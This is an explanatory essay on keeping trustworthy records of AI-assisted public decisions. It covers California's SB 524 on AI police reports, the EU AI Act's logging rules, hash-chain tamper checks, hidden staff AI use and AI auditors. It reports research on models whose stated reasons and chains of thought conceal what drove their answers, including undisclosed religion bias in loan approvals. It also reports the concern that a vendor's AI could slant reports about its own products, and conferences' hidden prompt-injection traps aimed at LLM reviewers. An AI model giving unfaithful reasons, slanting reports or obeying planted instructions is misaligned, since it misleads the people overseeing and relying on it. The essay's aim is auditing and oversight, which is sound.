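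The record should also give investigators the AI's instructions as they stood on the day it wrote the draft. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company selling both AI reports and other police technology has an interest in what the reports contain, and could train its AI to leave out its own products or describe them favorably. Comparing the draft with the final report would not reveal an omission, because the product would be missing from both. Instructions can also change for innocent reasons. Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred style from experience, so the same recording might produce different drafts in January and June.

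### What California requires

California was the first state to require police to keep the AI's draft. Utah had already passed a law requiring a label and a certification that the officer had checked the report, as EFF notes. California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026 as California's *Penal Code section 13663*. When police use AI to write any part of an official report:

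- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from.

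Summaries of the law disagree about what it requires. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits. But the statute covers only the "first draft", which it defines as the initial text produced solely by AI, and the audit trail it requires doesn't include edits. The confusion probably comes from an early version of the bill, which covered all drafts, according to the California Legislature. By the time an Assembly committee analysed the bill, it covered only the first. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, another firm's summary, gets this right. Some summaries also say the label must appear on every page, but the statute allows it within the body of the text instead.

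If the first draft is kept, anyone can compare it with the signed report and see what the officer changed overall, which is the most important thing to know. The comparison won't show the order of the changes or the reasons for them. The statute doesn't mention an officer's typed notes or the AI's instructions. It covers AI that works from camera recordings or dictated reports, so it may not apply to an officer who types an account into an ordinary chatbot.

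A draft isn't legally the officer's statement until the officer signs the final version. That is fair, since officers shouldn't have to defend sentences they rejected. The draft can still show a defence lawyer which of the AI's sentences the officer accepted.

There is more evidence that agencies have written policies than that they keep drafts. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the duties, including the one to keep the first draft. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an order dated December 31, 2025, bans AI-written reports and explains that the department must have a policy whether or not it uses AI. The department may soon need a longer policy, because it is considering AI tools for writing reports. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026)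 reports that it asked companies for information about these tools in July, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million.

An agency with a good policy could still break the law through its software settings. If it never turns on draft retention in Draft One, it has to save every draft some other way. If it links drafts to its footage, the software deletes them when the footage expires, even if the agency keeps the report for years. Axon warns agencies about this. EFF has promised to monitor compliance, but that will be hard for outsiders because California exempts many police investigation records from disclosure. Defence lawyers may be the first to find out which agencies don't have the first draft, when they ask for it in individual cases.

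### What the EU's logs will contain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. Developers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will begin with the rest of the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

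The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits systems, so a benefits system's log could show that version 4.2 processed file 412 at 09:12 and recommended refusal, without including the text of the summary or the officer's name.

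Article 26(6) covers logs that the AI system generates and the deployer controls. If the AI runs on the developer's computers and the officer clicks "approve" in the office's own case software, the office may control very little of the AI's log, and the record of the click may not count as part of that log. A careful office would keep both records under the same case number so that an investigator can compare them.

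Technical standards may supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes event logs among its controls. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 is about logging in AI systems and describes which events to record and how to structure the information. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, a company that follows a standard the EU has officially adopted for this purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

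Even a perfect system log would not record what the officer believed. It can prove that the summary was on the officer's screen for 105 seconds, but not that the officer doubted whether the woman still had a job. Someone has to ask the officer about that before the AI answers.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. If the text and log entries for one refusal take up 20 kilobytes, six years of decisions (72,000 files) come to 1.44 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The office needs to store the AI's instructions only once per version. Video of the officer's screen would take about 2.2 terabytes if each three-minute review took 30 megabytes. The office could afford that too, but it would have to record its staff's screens all day, and the video would add little to what the log of opened documents already shows.

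The main drawback of asking officers for a first view is the time it takes. At one minute per file, asking on all 1,000 files adds nearly 17 hours to the 50 that officers now spend each month. Asking on 100 files takes less than two hours and still gives an auditor a useful sample. The software should pick those files at random. If it asked only when the AI had recommended refusal, officers would soon learn that being asked meant a recommended refusal, and their first view would no longer be independent of the AI's advice.

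The rest should depend on what a mistake could do to someone and how easily they could undo it. A log and a label are enough for an AI that drafts appointment reminders. A refusal of benefits should have the whole sample record, and so should a police report that could help put someone in prison. Grants of benefits should be recorded as fully as refusals, even though nobody appeals them, because an auditor who has only the refusals can't tell whether the AI treats similar applicants differently.

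Records also carry risks. They contain details of people's wages, illnesses and family troubles, and the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. Someone must also search and edit the records whenever a court or an applicant asks for them. Axon's "disclosure headaches" are real, but an office can reduce them by keeping one orderly record per decision instead of leaving copies in emails and browser windows.

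An office generally needs a record for as long as someone can challenge the decision, so six months is often too short. In England, people generally have six years to bring a claim for breach of contract and three for personal injury. Under the EU's new product rules, an injured person has three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and usually loses the right to claim ten years after the product went on sale. California's rule that the draft must be kept as long as the report is simple and worth copying. If the benefits office deleted the AI's summary after six months and kept the letter for six years, its file would again name only the officer for the remaining five and a half years.

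## Checking that the record can be trusted

Suppose the woman who lost her job in March obtains the full record of her refusal. She might reasonably ask whether anyone has changed it since, whether the officer also used a chatbot that the office doesn't know about, and whether the reasons the AI gave were the real ones. Each kind of failure has its own sign and its own check:

| How the record fails | Sign | Check |
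|---|---|---|
| Someone alters it afterwards | It no longer matches a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) held outside the office | Compute the fingerprint again and compare |
| An officer uses an AI outside the recorded system | A long passage enters a letter in a single paste | Ask the officer about specific actions, and search the office's network logs |
| The AI's stated reason didn't drive its recommendation | The recommendation stays the same when the fact it cited changes | Run the AI again on edited copies of the file |
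| An audit repeats the conclusions in the file | The auditor never finds a fault that nobody had reported | Test the auditor with unreported faults and false accusations |
| Staff write for the record | Every first view says "not sure" | Ask officers to explain a few decisions aloud |

### Alteration

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that matches. In a hash chain, software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

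$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Suppose a manager reads the appeal and deletes the officer's question about whether the woman still had her job. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened. Real ones often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12, AI recommends refusal | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| 2 | 10:03, officer: "Probably refuse, but does she still work there?" | b72e | 09d5 |
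| 3 | 10:05, officer refuses | e380 | 71fc |

The third fingerprint depends on the second, so it changes even though the third entry doesn't. If the manager edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 09d5 where the record has b72e. But a manager who controls the software can replace the stored fingerprints too, and the chain will look consistent again.

To prevent this, the office can send its latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both. If the service signed e380 on 24 March, the manager can't produce an altered chain that ends in e380. The service receives only the fingerprint, not the woman's details. The manager could still change an entry before the office sends the first fingerprint that covers it, so sending one every few minutes is safer than one a month.

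Arslan (2026) used similar methods in *Audit Without Verification*, a study of AI auditors. Arslan published a timestamped plan before collecting the main data and recorded a fingerprint of the instructions to the AI models. Readers can therefore check that Arslan didn't invent the main hypothesis after seeing the results, which didn't support it.

A timestamp proves that a statement existed by a certain date, not that it was true. If the benefits software records a payslip as read when the officer only clicked past it, the chain will preserve that mistake. It would also have preserved the West Midlands chief constable's incorrect denials that his force used AI.

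### AI use outside the recorded system

An officer who photographs a file and asks a chatbot about it on their own phone leaves no trace in the office's record. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey, 34% of professionals, and about 27% of those in government, used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved. Melbourne Business School reports that in a survey of almost 50,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, over half of workers said they hid their AI use from their bosses. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes another survey, in which 38% had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing it and some used personal devices to avoid leaving a trace. People may understate use that could get them into trouble, and these figures don't show how often hidden use affected a decision.

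If someone could have declared AI use but didn't, that is weak evidence that they used none. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found such declarations in 1,167 of 16,300 recent economics working papers, or 7%, and warns that a missing declaration doesn't establish that the other authors worked without AI.

ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, tried to detect undisclosed use of language models by reviewers who had agreed not to use them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any language model to put two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14.4 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never write the right pair by chance. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000,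 and a person also checked every flagged review.

The trap flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, models sometimes ignored the instruction (most obeyed it in over 80% of tests), and reviewers could remove the phrases by rewording the AI's text. A flag is very strong evidence that a reviewer used AI, but a missing flag is only weak evidence that they didn't.

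NeurIPS, another large conference, also used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that reviewer Sören Auer saw them when he converted a paper to a Word document. He first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. The telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted, so finding one in a review would be weaker evidence of AI use than finding one of ICML's random pairs. Auer objects that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported the check.

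A benefits office could use this method in test files but shouldn't use it in real ones, because a hidden instruction in an applicant's documents could also affect the office's own AI. Giving officers an approved tool good enough that they have little reason to use AI on their phones would probably prevent more hidden use.

### Reasons that weren't causes

The AI in the benefits office gives a reason for each recommendation, such as "income above the limit". Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Either the stated reason or the chain of thought can leave out what led to the answer.

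One common test adds a suggested answer to a question and checks whether a model that adopts it acknowledges doing so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Results also depend on how the reasoning is scored. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one scoring method rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%. The same study found that models often mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so an office should store the reasoning too if the developer makes it available.

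*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a benefits office. It covered hiring, loans and university admissions, changing one feature of an application at a time and looking for changes in the decisions of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt too high in one and acceptable in the other. That difference in approval rates would mean 37 extra approvals per 1,000 applicants, and nobody would discover it by reading the reasons one file at a time.

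A stated reason sometimes matters. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between options and name a fact missing from one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the fact was already there. For the others, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a test on three other models didn't confirm the result.

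The same approach can check a single recommendation. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator edits a prompt, reruns the model and measures how often its behaviour changes. Google's Gemma 3 misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help predict which edits would matter, although similar tools had worked in tests where researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

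To test whether "income above the limit" was the reason for the AI's recommendation, the benefits office could lower the wage in a copy of the file and run the AI 30 times on each version. If the AI recommended refusal equally often, the wage wasn't determining the recommendation. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1 to $2. At that price, the office could investigate every appeal, provided it had kept a record of which AI model it used and the instructions it gave.

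The record should therefore label the text "reason the AI gave", not "reason for the recommendation". The text is still worth keeping because the officer read it and it may have persuaded them.

### Audits that only repeat

An office with thousands of records may ask another AI to audit them. Arslan's simulation shows how such an audit can go wrong. Six AI agents each handled one step of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps in some runs and none in others. Each agent filed a report, which could name the step where it suspected a fault had started. An AI auditor then had to say where the fault began. Arslan made 345,600 requests to each of the two models that played the agents.

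The auditor chose a step that some agent had already named in 95% of runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents, it identified the right step this often:

| What the auditor read | When an agent had named the right step | When no agent had |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| The same reports without the suspected step | 55.7% | 45.2% |
| The original documents | 76.7% | 60.3% |

An auditor who read the agents' wrong suspicions did much worse than random guessing, which would have been right 20% of the time. In Arslan's 7,996 fault-free runs where every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of runs when the agents ran on one model and 63% when they ran on the other.

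Removing the agents' suspicions doesn't always help, because some are correct. In the table, removing them raises the auditor's accuracy by about 41 points when the agents are wrong and lowers it by about 15 when they are right, so it improves overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than roughly 26% of the time. The GPT agents missed the true step in 59.5% of runs. The Claude Haiku 4.5 agents missed it in about 27%, close to their own break-even point, and removing their suspicions barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy.

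More capable auditors made the same mistake. When the GPT agents' suspicions were wrong, GPT-5 found the true step in 5% of runs if it saw those suspicions and 28% if it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 13.5% and 52.5%. In a second simulation, about software production, removing wrong suspicions helped even more, and removing correct ones did no clear harm. Both settings were artificial, and Arslan draws no conclusions about human organisations. But it would take an office little effort to have its auditor read the application, payslips, bank statements and employer's letter before seeing the heading "Routine refusal, ready to approve".

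A claim can also gain authority simply by passing from one program to another. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an AI that queries an "expert" tool about whether a task is risky. The tool is another language model, and it returns "High risk". The software stores that output as an observation, as it would a sensor reading, and the first AI then uses it as evidence, although nobody has observed anything new. Copilot's invented football match gained authority in much the same way.

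Romanchuk and Bondar argue that circular justification is unavoidable if software treats all tool results as observations and lets those results determine how far to trust a claim. To avoid this, they propose separating tools that observe the world, tools that calculate from observations, and tools that generate claims. In the benefits record, the payslip would be an observation, the total of two payslips a calculation, and the summary a generated claim.

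Their argument is about how software is built, and they offer no experiments. They also go too far in saying that a better model can't help. A second AI's opinion is evidence if the office has tested that AI on files with known errors, much as a medical test result is evidence when the test's error rate is known. Arslan's auditor did far better than chance when it read the original documents. But a second AI adds little if it has read only the first AI's summary.

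### Why people may not want an honest record

People often trust someone less for admitting to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the work didn't prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use.

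Some people will pay to punish AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports an experiment in which 491 people could spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of strangers who had counted emojis in pictures. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had used AI for every task. They also punished people more for only saying they had not used AI than for working without it while the researchers observed. An automatic log could therefore protect an officer who really did work without AI.

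The penalty may fade where AI is routine. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review code with different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, while a junior job title lowered ratings of identical code. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code. The researchers didn't check whether every participant noticed the AI label, but reviewers mentioned AI more often when the label was there.

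Benefits officers might judge each other as the engineers did, while applicants may react more like the public. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 points when nothing mentioned AI and 3.66 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. This difference is small and doesn't justify hiding AI use from applicants. If the software adds the same notice to every letter, officers don't have to disclose AI use themselves or stand out for doing so.

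The office has its own reasons to avoid keeping good records. If it tests its AI and finds that 5% of recommendations are wrong, a claimant's lawyer can use the result to show that managers knew about the errors. The law can counter this by holding missing records against the office too, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber when the company couldn't show what its reviewers had known.

Officers have the most to fear from detailed records. A record that an officer had a payslip open for 50 seconds helps an investigator, but a manager could use it to rank staff by speed. If one did, officers would soon learn to leave documents open while they did something else. The office could limit managers to monthly totals, let only auditors and investigators open individual records, and log each time they do. It should also tell staff what it collects. Deel, a company that sells personnel software,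 describes a firm whose founder discovered from network logs that an employee was using Claude without approval. The employee hadn't known that the firm could see those logs.

### Whether anyone owns the judgement

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that even a complete and accurate record can't establish who has adopted a decision as their own. Suppose two peer reviewers each take the same objection from an AI. One checks it against the paper, agrees with it and could defend it, while the other pastes it in without understanding it. A record can show that both objections came from the AI, but not whether either reviewer has adopted theirs. ICML's trap couldn't show this either, because it detected only that someone had used a model.

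Ye calls the second reviewer's objection an "unowned judgment". To prevent such judgments, Ye proposes that institutions choose points where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, answer challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. In peer review, these ownership checkpoints might cover a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. The benefits office could have one for whether the payslips still show the applicant's current income and another for the refusal. Ye doesn't think this requires a record of every prompt, and warns that detailed records can drive workers to private tools if managers treat AI use as a sign of less "real" work.

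Someone who favours provenance records can accept most of this and still reply that a checkpoint without a record proves no more than a signature does. An officer could tick "I understand and endorse this refusal" 1,000 times a month. The March record shows that the officer claimed to have considered the evidence but never opened the employer's letter. Records can sometimes prove that someone doesn't own a judgement, even though they can't prove ownership. Ye also accepts that records reveal influence that can't be seen in the finished work.

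Ye is right about the harder case, in which an officer opens every document for a plausible time and still can't explain the refusal. The office can detect this only by asking officers to explain their refusals. Asking about all 310 refusals in a month would take about 26 hours at five minutes each, but asking about 30 chosen at random would take two and a half hours. With three minutes to review each file, many officers would probably give poor answers.
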